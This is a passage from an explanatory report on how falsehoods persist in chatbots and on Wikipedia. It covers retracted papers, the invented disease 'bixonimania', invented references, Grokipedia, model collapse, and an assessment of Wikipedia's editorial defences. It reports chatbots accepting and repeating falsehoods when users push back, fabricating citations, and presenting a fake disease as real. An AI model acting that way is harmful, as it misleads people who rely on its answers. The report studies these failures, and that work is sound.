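Even so, the result suggests that a false claim can outlast the model that learned it. GPT-4o came out about four years after GPT-3, and a different company makes Claude, but each new model seems to have learned the phrase again from much the same text. Common Crawl has been collecting pages since 2007, and its older snapshots include pages that are no longer on the web. A developer who trains a new model on an old snapshot could therefore bring back a claim years after its source disappeared.

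Filtering the training data is hard because a filter that dropped every document containing the phrase would also drop the articles that explain why it is nonsense. Such a filter would work only for errors that someone has already noticed.

People also helped the phrase persist. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a Russian chemist spotted it in a published paper in November 2022, after reviewers and editors at several journals had let it through. By February 2025, a Google Scholar search found nearly two dozen articles that used it. The publisher Elsevier defended one of them, a paper on bacterial cellulose, saying the phrase was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction. It isn't clear how many of the papers got the phrase from a language model, since translation software could also have produced it.

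### Retracted papers in models' memory

Retracted papers are a useful test of what models learn about withdrawn claims, because each retraction has a public date. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) chose 161 papers that had received a lot of attention online and been retracted before October 2023. He gave their titles and abstracts to three open-weight models that couldn't search the web, and asked whether each paper had been retracted. The models' training data extended at least nine months past the last of these retractions.

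The best model, GPT OSS 120B, identified 29 of the 161 papers (18%) as retracted. Gemma 3 27B identified 25 and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19. The models had evidently absorbed some information about retractions, because all three identified the same 14 papers, and random guessing at those rates would have produced an overlap of fewer than one paper on average. But when a model gave a detailed reason for a retraction, the reason was usually wrong.

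Given the full text of papers that journals hadn't retracted, the models wrongly called a paper retracted in 55 of about 49,000 usable answers, or 0.1%, so an answer of "retracted" is useful evidence. An answer of "not retracted" is very weak evidence, because the models gave it for 82–88% of the retracted papers and almost all of the others. It lowers the odds that a paper is retracted by only 12–18%.

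These figures may understate what the models had learned. The models often replied that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction, which suggests that they used only the text they had been given. Thelwall can't tell whether the models had lost the information about the retractions or had stored it but didn't retrieve it when given a title and abstract.

Most people who ask a chatbot about a paper don't think to ask whether a journal has retracted it. In an earlier study that was closer to ordinary use, Thelwall and others asked ChatGPT to assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers got relatively high scores, according to the University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors*.

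One likely reason is that the web has many mentions of a high-profile paper, in press reports, social media and later research, but fewer of its retraction. The imbalance may be even greater for Wikipedia hoaxes, because journals publish retraction notices, while administrators who delete a hoax article usually don't publish anything that a later model could learn from.

### Does search solve the problem?

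Thelwall concludes that models can't tell retracted papers from valid ones unless they check online. Online checking helps, but it was far from reliable when Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools in the summer of 2025 (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). They chose 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited in a large database of retractions and five retracted shortly before the test. For each paper, they asked every tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper. Then they asked whether the paper had been retracted, and why.

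| Tool | Papers with all five answers right (of 15) | Papers included in overviews without a warning | Ratings that changed when the question was repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 7% |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 16% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 3% |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 16% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 23% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 11% |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 11% |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 25% |
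| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 9% |

The bottom three are products made specifically for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that several of them search their own fixed databases, which the companies don't regularly update with new retractions. If so, retrieval helped these tools much less than it usually does, because they couldn't find a correction until the company added it to the database.

The scoring was strict, counting an answer as wrong if it called a paper "controversial" or "heavily criticized" without stating that the journal had retracted it. Fifteen papers are also too few to rank tools whose scores differ by one or two.

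In a test on stem-cell research, chatbots also often named retracted papers without warning that they had been retracted. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took the conclusions of 93 retracted papers and asked three chatbots which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in about half of all 93 answers. Grok 3 mentioned it in about a third. The chatbots were right to name the retracted papers, since the question asked for them, but they should have included warnings. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes another test, in which 21 chatbots screened a list of 132 publications. They didn't reliably identify the retracted ones and gave different results for the same prompt.

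### The invented eye disease

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They described it in two fake preprints (research papers released without peer review). In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she lists some of the clues she left for human readers. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the methods section states that the whole paper is made up.

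By April 2024, chatbots were presenting the disease as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some of the questions named the disease, but others only described discoloured eyelids and blue light. A model can improvise an answer about any invented term in a question, as Jung and Gonen found, but it could hardly have guessed the word "bixonimania" from a list of symptoms.

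Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show students how text gets from the web into a model's training data. But at least the first answers probably came from retrieval, because these chatbots were describing the disease within a few months of its invention, and developers need months to train and release a model.

She told Scientific American that when she described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested possibilities such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and reached bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned screen time. The published examples are individual answers, so they show that chatbots could give the false diagnosis but not how often patients would have received it.

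Two years later the answers were more cautious but inconsistent. In March 2026 ChatGPT called bixonimania "likely a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", and a few days later described it as a proposed new subtype of a real condition. Copilot said it wasn't widely recognized, but cited articles and case reports as evidence for it. The American Council on Science and Health's *Should you trust an AI doctor?* (2026) repeats these answers from a report in *Nature*.

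All of these answers date from before the source was corrected. The server posted one of the preprints, *Bixonimania* by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), on 6 May 2024 and withdrew it 704 days later, on 10 April 2026, for "fabricated and non-authentic content". *Nature* had described the experiment three days before the withdrawal. The case therefore shows how easily a false claim can get into chatbots' answers, but provides little evidence of how quickly it disappears from them.

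### What happens after a correction appears

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has tested this more directly. From February 2026, its reporters asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before publishing a fact check, and again afterwards. In the first five months they listed 39 major errors, 33 from before publication and six from after. Five of the six repeated an earlier mistake. In the sixth, Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but wrongly said he wasn't the mayor.

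Some of the corrected answers cited the charity's articles, which is good evidence that retrieval produced the corrections. In other cases the chatbots may have found corrections elsewhere, since other outlets covered many of the same stories. Full Fact's list groups several models' mistakes about one claim into a single entry and doesn't give the number of questions asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from it.

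Google and OpenAI objected to the method. Google said Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. OpenAI also said the test didn't represent ordinary ChatGPT, and that many prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. These objections cast more doubt on the number of errors than on the improvement after publication, because Full Fact used the same developer channels before and after.

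Fact checks are unusually easy for a chatbot to use because each one states the false claim and rejects it. When administrators delete a Wikipedia hoax that nobody has written about, a search may find nothing. That could prevent some errors, since Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with search often avoid describing things that don't exist. But if a copy survives, like the one on a shopping site that still credits Alan MacMasters with inventing the toaster, the search may find the copy and no correction.

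### Newer models are better at finding facts than at rejecting false ones

Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots with search on news questions in early 2026. Four of the six answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, with Gemini 3 Flash the most accurate at 95.6%. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and the older, smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 69.0%. The best systems in earlier tests of this kind had scored roughly 70–80%. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, scores fell by an average of 16–17%, so ordinary users probably get wrong answers more often than the chatbots gave them in the multiple-choice test.

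Over 70% of the errors came from retrieving the wrong source or failing to find a relevant one. When a model found the right source, it almost always answered correctly. This suggests that a chatbot will also repeat a false page if the search returns one.

When the chatbots answered questions in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language news outlet. A false statement on English Wikipedia can therefore reach Hindi speakers through a chatbot even if nobody adds it to the Hindi edition. The chatbots were also less accurate in Hindi (79%) than in the other languages (89–91%).

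The same models did much worse when a question contained a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues changed details in questions about real events, as a user might by misremembering a story. Models that had scored 88–96% on accurate questions fell to 19–70%, and the most vulnerable one accepted the invented details 64% of the time. People who have read a hoax are likely to include its false claim in their questions, for example by asking when MacMasters invented the toaster.

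A model may also accept a falsehood when a user pushes back. In an audit described in RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, researchers asked several models more than 40,000 questions about popular films and novels. After subtle prompting, Gemini and DeepSeek accepted and repeated falsehoods nearly half the time. ChatGPT and Grok did so less often, and Claude did so least often.

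Professional language makes false claims harder for models to reject. Omar and colleagues tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts, including hospital discharge notes and health myths from social media. According to *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, they found that safety filters couldn't reliably tell true claims from invented ones in familiar clinical wording. People judging Wikipedia hoaxes made a similar mistake when they trusted the articles that looked most like real ones.

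Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests, and the gap between GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash shows how much difference a newer model can make. The progress is clearest on accurate questions about well-covered events. But an obscure hoax has few other sources to contradict it, and many of the people asking about it will already believe it, so their questions are likely to assume it is true.

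### How an invented reference gains real citations

Chatbots also add false content, including references to papers that don't exist. Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write six reviews on mental health topics and checked all 176 citations. The model invented 35 (20%), and 64 of the 141 real ones contained errors, according to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*. In the stem-cell test, DeepSeek invented references in 82 of its 93 answers. It also invented references for all 20 sound papers that Yao and colleagues added as a comparison, so the retractions didn't cause the problem.

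These invented references have many chances to enter real papers. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* cites a survey in which nearly 70% of mental health scientists said they used ChatGPT for research-related tasks. Once a journal has printed an invented reference, other authors can copy it without looking for the paper. Google Scholar also lists some works only because other papers cite them, so a search for the title may find an entry that seems to confirm the paper exists.

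Topaz and colleagues found that a model rarely repeats a fake reference and usually makes up a different one. Most fake references therefore probably appear only once, unless an author copies one from another paper. A fake that comes with a document is more likely to spread, because someone who searches for it will find something.

A paper in the medical journal *Cureus* cited the bixonimania preprint and described bixonimania as an emerging condition that discolours the skin around the eyes. *Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this mention in a peer-reviewed journal made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That would be a case of circular citation with chatbots as the readers. The explanation is plausible, but nobody compared the chatbots' answers just before and after the *Cureus* paper appeared.

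### Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a model

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model Grok, in October 2025. Many of the articles are adapted from Wikipedia. Errors in an AI-written encyclopedia could reach other chatbots through training data or search results. Two studies have compared Grokipedia's sources with Wikipedia's.

*What did Elon change?* (2025) used the ratings that Wikipedia's editors give to frequently discussed sources.

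| Wikipedia editors' rating of the source | Share of Wikipedia's citations | Share of Grokipedia's citations |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

Grokipedia cites at least one blacklisted source in 5.5% of its articles, about nine times the share on Wikipedia. The comparison favours Wikipedia, because its editors wrote the source ratings and try to follow them. Most citations on both sites are to sources outside these three groups.

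*Epistemic Substitution* (2025) avoids that problem by sorting sources by type. It compares 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles with the Grokipedia articles on the same subjects. A check in September 2026 added 200 pairs on subjects that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important. In both sets, academic and news sources made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's. The academic share was lower in 69% of the first set of pairs and 88% of the second. Grokipedia also had fewer citations per 1,000 words.

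Neither comparison measures how many of Grokipedia's statements are false. Government web pages and journal articles can both be right or wrong, and Wiki Education's review found that AI text often cites good sources that don't support what it says. But fewer citations do give readers fewer ways to check a claim.

### Model collapse is a different problem

As more of the web comes from language models, developers will train new models partly on the output of old ones. Researchers have warned that this could lead to "model collapse", in which each generation loses some of the rarer information. Suppose that one sentence in 10,000 mentions an obscure village, and that a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. If it writes 10,000 sentences, the chance that none of them mentions the village is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. A new model trained only on those sentences would then have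 no way to learn about the village, and neither would its successors. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that language models got worse when each one trained on the previous one's output.

Mixing in human text largely prevents this. Shumailov and colleagues saw much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data in each round of training. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) found that errors kept growing when model output replaced the human text, but stayed within a limit when the output was added to it. Adding is closer to what happens on the web, where about three-quarters of recently sampled pages had no AI-generated text.

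Model collapse would tend to erase a hoax that appears on one little-read page, along with true facts about obscure villages, because both are rare in the training data. A false claim on hundreds of websites, such as the claim that the coati is also called the "Brazilian aardvark", would be common enough to survive. Keeping old human text in the training data protects rare facts, but it also preserves any hoaxes in that text.

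## Which editorial defences worked

Chatbots can't pick up a false claim from Wikipedia if editors keep it off the site, and they have less time to pick it up if editors remove it quickly. Wikipedia's volunteers have added several defences against false content since 2005, but few researchers have compared what happened with a defence to what happened before it or without it. Counting the hoaxes caught isn't enough to tell whether a defence worked, because editors might have caught some of them anyway.

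### Limits on who may create an article

In May 2005 an anonymous user created a Wikipedia biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler that falsely linked him to the Kennedy assassinations. It stayed up for about four months. Seigenthaler complained in a newspaper article that November, and Wikipedia soon stopped letting people create articles without an account. The Signpost (2018) dates the change to December 2005, and Kumar and colleagues date it to January 2006.

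The account requirement is a low barrier, because anyone can register in a minute. All 21,218 hoax articles in the main study came from registered accounts. The rule also doesn't cover edits to existing articles, so an anonymous user could still add the claim about Seigenthaler to a biography somebody else had started. Its clearest benefit is that editors can check the other edits of whoever created a new article, which is how the Jacob Isaacson hoax was exposed.

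Editors later wanted a stricter limit, under which only "confirmed" accounts, generally those at least four days old with ten edits, could publish an article directly. The Wikimedia Foundation turned down a trial in 2011 but agreed to a six-month one that began on 14 September 2017. Editors made the limit permanent in April 2018, with 88.8% in favour.

According to The Signpost, the foundation wanted to learn how the trial affected newcomers, page creation and reviewing. Hoaxes weren't among the outcomes, but Kumar's older data allow a rough estimate. The stricter limit would have delayed at least 60% of the failed hoaxes and at least 25% of the successful ones, because their creators had registered less than an hour earlier. It would therefore mainly have saved patrollers from dealing with hoaxes they were already catching. It would also have delayed at least 3% of legitimate articles.

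The same limit now delays newcomers who register to post a chatbot's article, but not established editors who post one.

### Patrol of new articles

Patrollers reached 80% of new articles within an hour and were fairly good at recognizing hoaxes. Kumar and colleagues count 12,901 hoaxes that patrollers flagged and 2,692 that they let through, so patrollers caught 83% of these. The true share must be lower, because any hoax that nobody has found also got past them. If there were 1,000 undiscovered hoaxes, the share would be 78%.

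These numbers don't show how many of the hoaxes would have lasted without patrol. The best available evidence for that is the fall in known hoaxes after patrol began in November 2007. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* lists 190 hoaxes that lasted more than a month after patrol or attracted press coverage. More than half date from 2005 to 2007, or at least 32 a year. Another 83 date from December 2007 to August 2016, or about 9.5 a year.

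Some of this drop must come from undiscovered later hoaxes, but a simple calculation suggests that they can't account for all of it. When the researchers collected the list, in about 2022, a typical hoax from the first group was 16 years old and one from the second group was 10. If people wrote equally many lasting hoaxes per year in both periods, and editors are at least as likely to find a hoax early in its life as late, the second group should have at least 10/16 as many known hoaxes per year as the first, or about 20. The list has fewer than half that many.

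Patrol is a likelier cause of the rest of the drop than the account requirement, which had already applied for nearly two years. Patrollers were flagging about 1,600 hoaxes a year. But Elebiary and Ciampaglia point out that editing on English Wikipedia also peaked at about this time. With fewer people writing articles after the peak, fewer were probably writing hoaxes, and fewer were around to find old ones. Patrol probably reduced the number of lasting hoaxes, but the list can't show by how much.

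Patrol may work less well against AI text. Most failed hoaxes looked wrong because they had hardly any links or markup, and language models can supply both. Sage Ross of Wiki Education said that editors used to judge how far to trust contributors by whether they wrote coherently and seemed to know the subject, but that plausible AI text "really breaks down those signals". A patroller who clears a page in minutes relies on such signals more than an editor with time to read the sources.

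### Review before publication

Newcomers to English Wikipedia can also submit a draft through Articles for Creation, where volunteers decide whether it becomes an article. Reviewers check first for serious violations such as copied text, then whether the subject belongs in an encyclopedia, and finally whether the draft is neutral enough. They also require inline references, which would stop an unsourced page like the one on Jar'Edo Wens but not necessarily an AI-written draft with twenty well-formatted footnotes.

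*Accept, decline, postpone* (Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker, 2014) measured the drawbacks of draft review. Reviewers were reasonably quick, handling 65.5% of submitted drafts within a day, though 11% waited more than a week. The bigger problem was that 29.4% of newcomers' drafts never reached a reviewer. Other editors also contributed less to drafts than to articles that went straight onto the site, probably because search engines don't list drafts and no articles link to them.

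From February 2011, newcomers who created pages produced fewer articles that lasted at least 30 days. Schneider and colleagues attribute this decline to the draft process, but their chart makes that a little less certain, because newcomers' use of drafts rose most sharply from the middle of that year, months after the decline began. They were studying newcomers' output, so they didn't count the false drafts that reviewers stopped.

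Better evidence exists on a system that holds back edits to existing articles. The Wikimedia Foundation and its German chapter developed software called FlaggedRevs, which shows readers the latest approved version of a page. Edits by people with new accounts, or none, wait until a trusted editor approves them. Account holders become trusted automatically once they have edited enough.

Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, examined how editing changed in 17 language editions when communities introduced this kind of moderation. It was very effective at hiding low-quality edits from readers. It had at most moderate effects on the overall amount and quality of editing, though critics had feared that the wait would drive contributors away and that reviewing would overload experienced editors. The researchers did find some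 evidence that it discouraged people without accounts.

This is the strongest study of any of Wikipedia's defences, because it covers many communities and looks for harm as well as benefit. But the reviewers are mainly looking for vandalism and obvious mistakes. A reviewer will probably approve a plausible false sentence with a footnote unless they open the source. The system also lets trusted editors publish immediately, so it wouldn't delay a regular contributor who pastes in a chatbot's mistake. It should therefore work well against Magnus's sillier fibs, such as a naked Hegel chanting in Latin, but much less well against the main problem Wiki Education found in AI text, which is that the sources are real and relevant but don't support the claims.

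### Speedy deletion

Speedy deletion shortens the time between someone recognizing a hoax and an administrator deleting it. Administrators removed 95% of the flagged articles that they eventually deleted within a week of flagging. Speedy deletion skips the ordinary deletion discussion, which lasts seven days. This makes a large difference for a hoax that a patroller spots in its first hour, but it shortens the life of a ten-year-old hoax by only about 0.2%.

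Wikipedia's criteria for speedy deletion allow administrators to use it only on pages with no practical chance of surviving a discussion, since only an administrator can reverse a deletion. This caution can delay the removal of a hoax. In 2020, an editor tagged the article on Mustelodon, a made-up mammal, as a blatant hoax, but another editor objected, so the article went to a discussion.

In August 2025 English Wikipedia extended speedy deletion to AI-generated pages that no person seems to have reviewed. The rule has two tests. The first, according to Heise's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, is whether the page contains words a chatbot would address to its user, such as "Here is your article about…". Anyone who read the page before posting it would have removed them. The second is whether the citations are fabricated or plainly irrelevant. 404 Media gives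 the example of beetle research cited in an article on computer science.

林 describes the rule, known as G15, as it stood in October 2026. Odd technical markup left over from a chatbot also counts as evidence. An administrator has to consider innocent explanations, such as a typing error or a dead link, and one bad citation isn't conclusive. A high score from an AI detector isn't valid grounds for speedy deletion. The page's creator can object on the discussion page or ask for a review after the deletion.

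These tests should keep wrongful deletions rare, because few human writers would leave a chatbot's greeting at the top of an article. But an author can pass the first test by deleting one line. The second test misses most of the bad citations that Wiki Education found, because those led to real, relevant sources. The rule also applies only to whole pages, so editors can't use it on an AI-written paragraph in an old article.

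### The ban on AI-written article text

English Wikipedia's first guideline on AI-written articles was short and applied only to new articles. Willison (2025) quotes the version of 24 November 2025, which ruled out using language models to write articles "from scratch". Editors replaced it on 20 March 2026, after complaints about AI text had begun to overwhelm them, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles* reports that the vote was 40 to 2.

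Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the change, was worried about AI agents as well as people using chatbots. Earlier that month, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) quotes Lebleu as saying that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". Another editor, David Lovett, thought the new guideline still wasn't strict enough.

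Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using a model to write or rewrite article text, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions if they follow separate instructions. Within a week editors had narrowed the first exception to "basic copyedits", the wording quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). The guideline warns that a model asked only for light editing can still change a sentence so that its source no longer supports it.

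The translation exception permits a known source of errors. The Open Knowledge Association's translators added unsupported sentences to articles whose originals had proper footnotes, and their work would still be allowed if they followed the instructions.

The share of new pages that Pangram's detector flagged fell from about 20% in late 2025 to 15–16% in early 2026. The November guideline is a more likely cause than the ban, which editors adopted only after most of the first quarter of 2026 had passed. The guideline came earlier and covered new articles, which are what Pangram measured. A switch to newer models could also explain the fall, and people who knew about the rules may have disguised their text better. One way to find out would be to run the same detector on editions with and without a ban over the same months.

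German Wikipedia would be useful in such a comparison. Its editors adopted a broad ban in February 2026 with almost two-thirds in favour, according to Heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. German Wikipedia too allows AI translation, as well as AI help with research and finding errors. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports that some opponents argued so large a change should have needed a full two-thirds, and that others felt the ban left the encyclopedia stuck in the past.

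### Warnings before an edit

A ban works only on people who know about it. Since 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia's visual editor has shown a warning when someone pastes in a long enough passage that carries hidden information from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek. The person must either remove the text or give a reason for keeping it. The software can't recognize text that has lost the hidden information, and it doesn't check whether the claims are true.

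This feature is too new to have results, but something similar seems to have worked at Wiki Education. With training and automatic warnings, 5% of its participants added AI text to articles in autumn 2025, far below the quarter it had expected. No comparison group went without the warnings, and many participants were students whose instructors would see their work, which gave them a stronger reason to comply than an anonymous newcomer has. Still, the drop is much larger than the one in Pangram's figures for the whole site, and most of the term was over before the November guideline took effect.

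### Cleaning up after one editor

WikiProject AI Cleanup, which volunteers founded in 2023, has more than 200 registered members. Its guide tells them to open the source for any suspicious sentence and check whether it supports the claim. If it doesn't, they use a tool called WikiBlame to find out who added the passage, and look at that editor's other recent additions. The guide recommends talking to the editor first. Volunteers can take cases too big for one person to a public noticeboard.

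Checking an editor's other edits exposed Zhemao's articles and Legolas2186's false quotations, and it probably explains why Halavais's planted errors disappeared so fast. The same method can often find AI-generated text, since a person who saves time with a chatbot once is likely to do it again. But checking every claim takes a lot of work. Wiki Education needed about half its staff for a month to go through 178 articles.

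Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal describes a way to avoid most of that work. Once editors have established that someone has a history of adding AI text, they may remove that person's contributions without checking each one, if the contributions match the timing and pattern of edits that are very likely AI-generated. Editors must agree on the removal at a noticeboard unless the person has been blocked for AI use, is inactive, or has admitted using AI and agreed to the clean-up. If the person is the only significant author of an article, an administrator can delete it if nobody objects within five days.

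Anyone may restore the text, but they must first check it against its sources and take responsibility for it. At least for these editors, this closes the main gap in Wikipedia's sourcing rule, which is that a citation normally protects a sentence until somebody finds a specific problem with it. Their text is removed unless somebody confirms that the citation is good.

Editors will remove some accurate text this way, and nobody seems to have published a count of how much true or false material they have removed. Losing accurate text looks reasonable when nearly every cited sentence by a person has failed a check, but it is harder to justify when failures are occasional. The guideline sets no minimum error rate.

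Volunteers also work through articles that have no sources. This can catch old hoaxes that patrol missed, and it led to the discovery of the Isaacson hoax after 17 years. Tagging an article as unsourced does little by itself. The Jar'Edo Wens article stayed up for more than five years after an editor tagged it. Checking unsourced articles is also a poor defence against AI text, which usually comes with references.

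### Comparing a claim with its source

When an article cites a real source that doesn't support its text, the most direct defence is to read the source. Software could help by first flagging the sentences that don't seem to match. 林 reports that one volunteer has built an AI tool that does this, and that Lebleu says it still makes mistakes, but 林 gives no error rate.

A tool's error rate matters less in articles where most citations are bad. Suppose a tool correctly classifies 90% of good citations and 90% of bad ones. In an AI-written article where 80 of 100 citations are bad, it would flag 72 bad ones and two good ones, so an editor could trust almost every flag. In an ordinary article with five bad citations in 100, it would flag four or five bad ones and nine or ten good ones, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. Even an imperfect tool could therefore save a lot of time on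 articles that volunteers already suspect, but using it across all of Wikipedia would produce mostly false alarms.

The tool could also approve a bad citation, and a busy volunteer may trust that approval and move on. It also needs the text of the source, which it often won't have for a printed book or a paywalled article. Even if it compared claims with sources perfectly, it would still approve the claim that Alan MacMasters invented the toaster, because the newspapers that Alex cited did report that.

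RetractionBot is the closest this idea has come to being tested. Editors corrected citations faster once the bot had flagged them, which suggests that volunteers will act on notices about specific footnotes if the notices are usually right. A bot that only looks up retractions is probably right far more often than a tool that has to interpret sources.

### What false accusations cost

All of these defences sometimes catch honest contributors. Kumar and colleagues found 21,218 confirmed hoaxes and 960 genuine articles that somebody had flagged as hoaxes and other editors later cleared, so about one flag in 23 was wrong. The true share is probably higher, since a genuine article that editors deleted by mistake would count as a hoax in the data.

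Many of the wrongly flagged articles were presumably by newcomers who didn't yet know how to format a page. Kumar and colleagues worried that wrongful deletions would discourage them from contributing. A research summary quoted by infoDOCKET (2014) reports that new editors whose articles were deleted were less likely to continue. The deletions may not explain the whole difference, because some of those editors had only come to advertise something and would have left anyway. But Wikipedia depends on new volunteers, and those who leave can't help find later hoaxes.

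An accusation of using AI is harder to answer than an accusation of writing a hoax. A writer can clear a genuine article by producing a book that mentions the subject, but someone who wrote every word unaided usually can't prove it. If volunteers ran a detector on 1,000 new pages, 850 of them by human writers, and it wrongly flagged 1% of human writing, eight or nine people would be wrongly suspected. The same people might be flagged repeatedly if their natural style resembles a chatbot's.

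Wikipedia's guideline says that some people write like language models, and that editors need more than style to justify a sanction. It recommends checking whether the text complies with content policies. That test is also better for readers, because a false sentence does the same harm whoever wrote it. Whitney Lew James, who teaches first-year writing at the University of Notre Dame, told Wiki Education's panel that she handles flagged student work "very carefully".

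### The defences compared

The defences with the best evidence come first in the table. The ratings show how well each one works against the falsehoods in the second column.

| Defence | Falsehoods it works on best | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approving edits before readers see them | Vandalism and obvious errors by new or anonymous users | Strong: data from 17 language editions |
| RetractionBot's notices | Citations of retracted papers | Fairly strong: faster correction after a notice, though not a randomized test |
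| Patrol | Crude hoax articles | Fairly strong: 83% of known hoaxes caught, and fewer lasting hoaxes after 2007 |
| Training and warnings | AI text from people who would follow the rules if they knew them | Moderate: 5% of participants added AI text when the trend predicted 25% |
| Checking one editor's other work | Repeated false statements with plausible footnotes | Moderate: several well-documented cases, but no success rate |
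| Speedy deletion | Blatant hoaxes and careless AI pages that someone has already noticed | Moderate for quick removal; it doesn't help anyone find them |
| Limits on new accounts | Hoaxes and AI articles by people who have just registered | Weak: inferred from the age of hoaxers' accounts |
| Draft review | Unsourced articles by newcomers | Weak: researchers measured the costs but not the falsehoods stopped |
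| Drives on unsourced articles | Old hoaxes with no references | Weak: individual finds such as Isaacson |
| The March 2026 ban | AI text from editors who obey it | Weak: most of the measured fall came too early |
| AI tools that compare claims with sources | Real sources that don't support the text | Very weak: no known error rate |

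## Forecasting how long AI-generated falsehoods will last

Editorial defences affect how many falsehoods get onto Wikipedia each day and how long each one stays. Those two things determine how many are on the site at any moment. Nobody has published survival times for AI-written errors, so a forecast has to start from hoaxes and other old errors and adjust for how AI-written ones differ.

### How arrivals and survival times combine

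If falsehoods arrive at a steady rate and editors remove them at the same rate, then

falsehoods standing = arrivals per day × average survival in days

This is Little's law, from the mathematics of queues. If 20 customers an hour enter a café and stay half an hour on average, about ten are there at any time.

The table gives an illustrative example for false articles. The percentages resemble those for hoaxes, but the average survival times are assumptions.

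| Share of false articles | Average survival | Contribution to the overall average |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | Under a day, counted as zero | 0 days |
| 4% | 10 days | 0.4 days |
| 3% | 150 days | 4.5 days |
| 1% | 4 years (1,460 days) | 14.6 days |
| All | | 19.5 days |

If 100 false articles arrived each day, readers could find about 1,950 of them at any one time. About 1,460 of those, or three-quarters, would come from the 1% that last four years on average, even though a typical false article in this example lasts less than a day.

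If overloaded reviewers catch 84% of falsehoods on the first day instead of 92%, and the rest survive in the same proportions as before, twice as many get through. The average lifespan then rises to 39 days, and the number standing at any time rises to 3,900. Similarly, Shi and colleagues cite a study that found editors took nearly twice as long to undo vandalism while an anti-vandalism bot was out of service.

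More arrivals would multiply this effect. With 300 a day and the lower catch rate, 11,700 false articles would be standing. The number would grow even more if reviewers could catch only 92 a day however many arrived. At 200 arrivals a day, 108 would then get past them instead of eight, and the number standing would eventually exceed 26,000. A fixed limit is probably too harsh an assumption, because reviewers can reject a crude fake in seconds.

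Finding old falsehoods sooner would greatly reduce the number standing. If the last 1% survived two years on average instead of four, that number would fall from 1,950 to 1,220, enough to offset a 60% rise in new falsehoods.

A steady state also takes years to develop. Chatbots came into wide use about four years ago. Suppose people had added falsehoods at a constant rate since then, and each one in the longest-lasting group had a constant chance of being removed and lasted four years on average. That group would have reached only 63% of its final size. The number of AI-written falsehoods could therefore keep growing for years even if people added no more per day than they do now.

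Single false statements are a bigger problem than false articles because they don't go through new-page patrol. Half of P.D. Magnus's planted errors survived two days. If half of all false statements got past the first day and then lasted as long as the surviving articles in the table, false statements would last about 122 days on average. If 100 were added each day, about 12,200 would be present at any one time.

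### What AI changes

AI detectors have flagged up to a fifth of new pages and drafts, but the formula depends on the number of false statements, including those in older articles. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks* provides some of the data needed. In December 2025, 78,460 edits to English Wikipedia added a citation through the visual editor. A Wikimedia Foundation researcher checked 51 claims from accounts with fewer than ten edits. About a quarter had no support in the cited source, and another quarter had only partial support.

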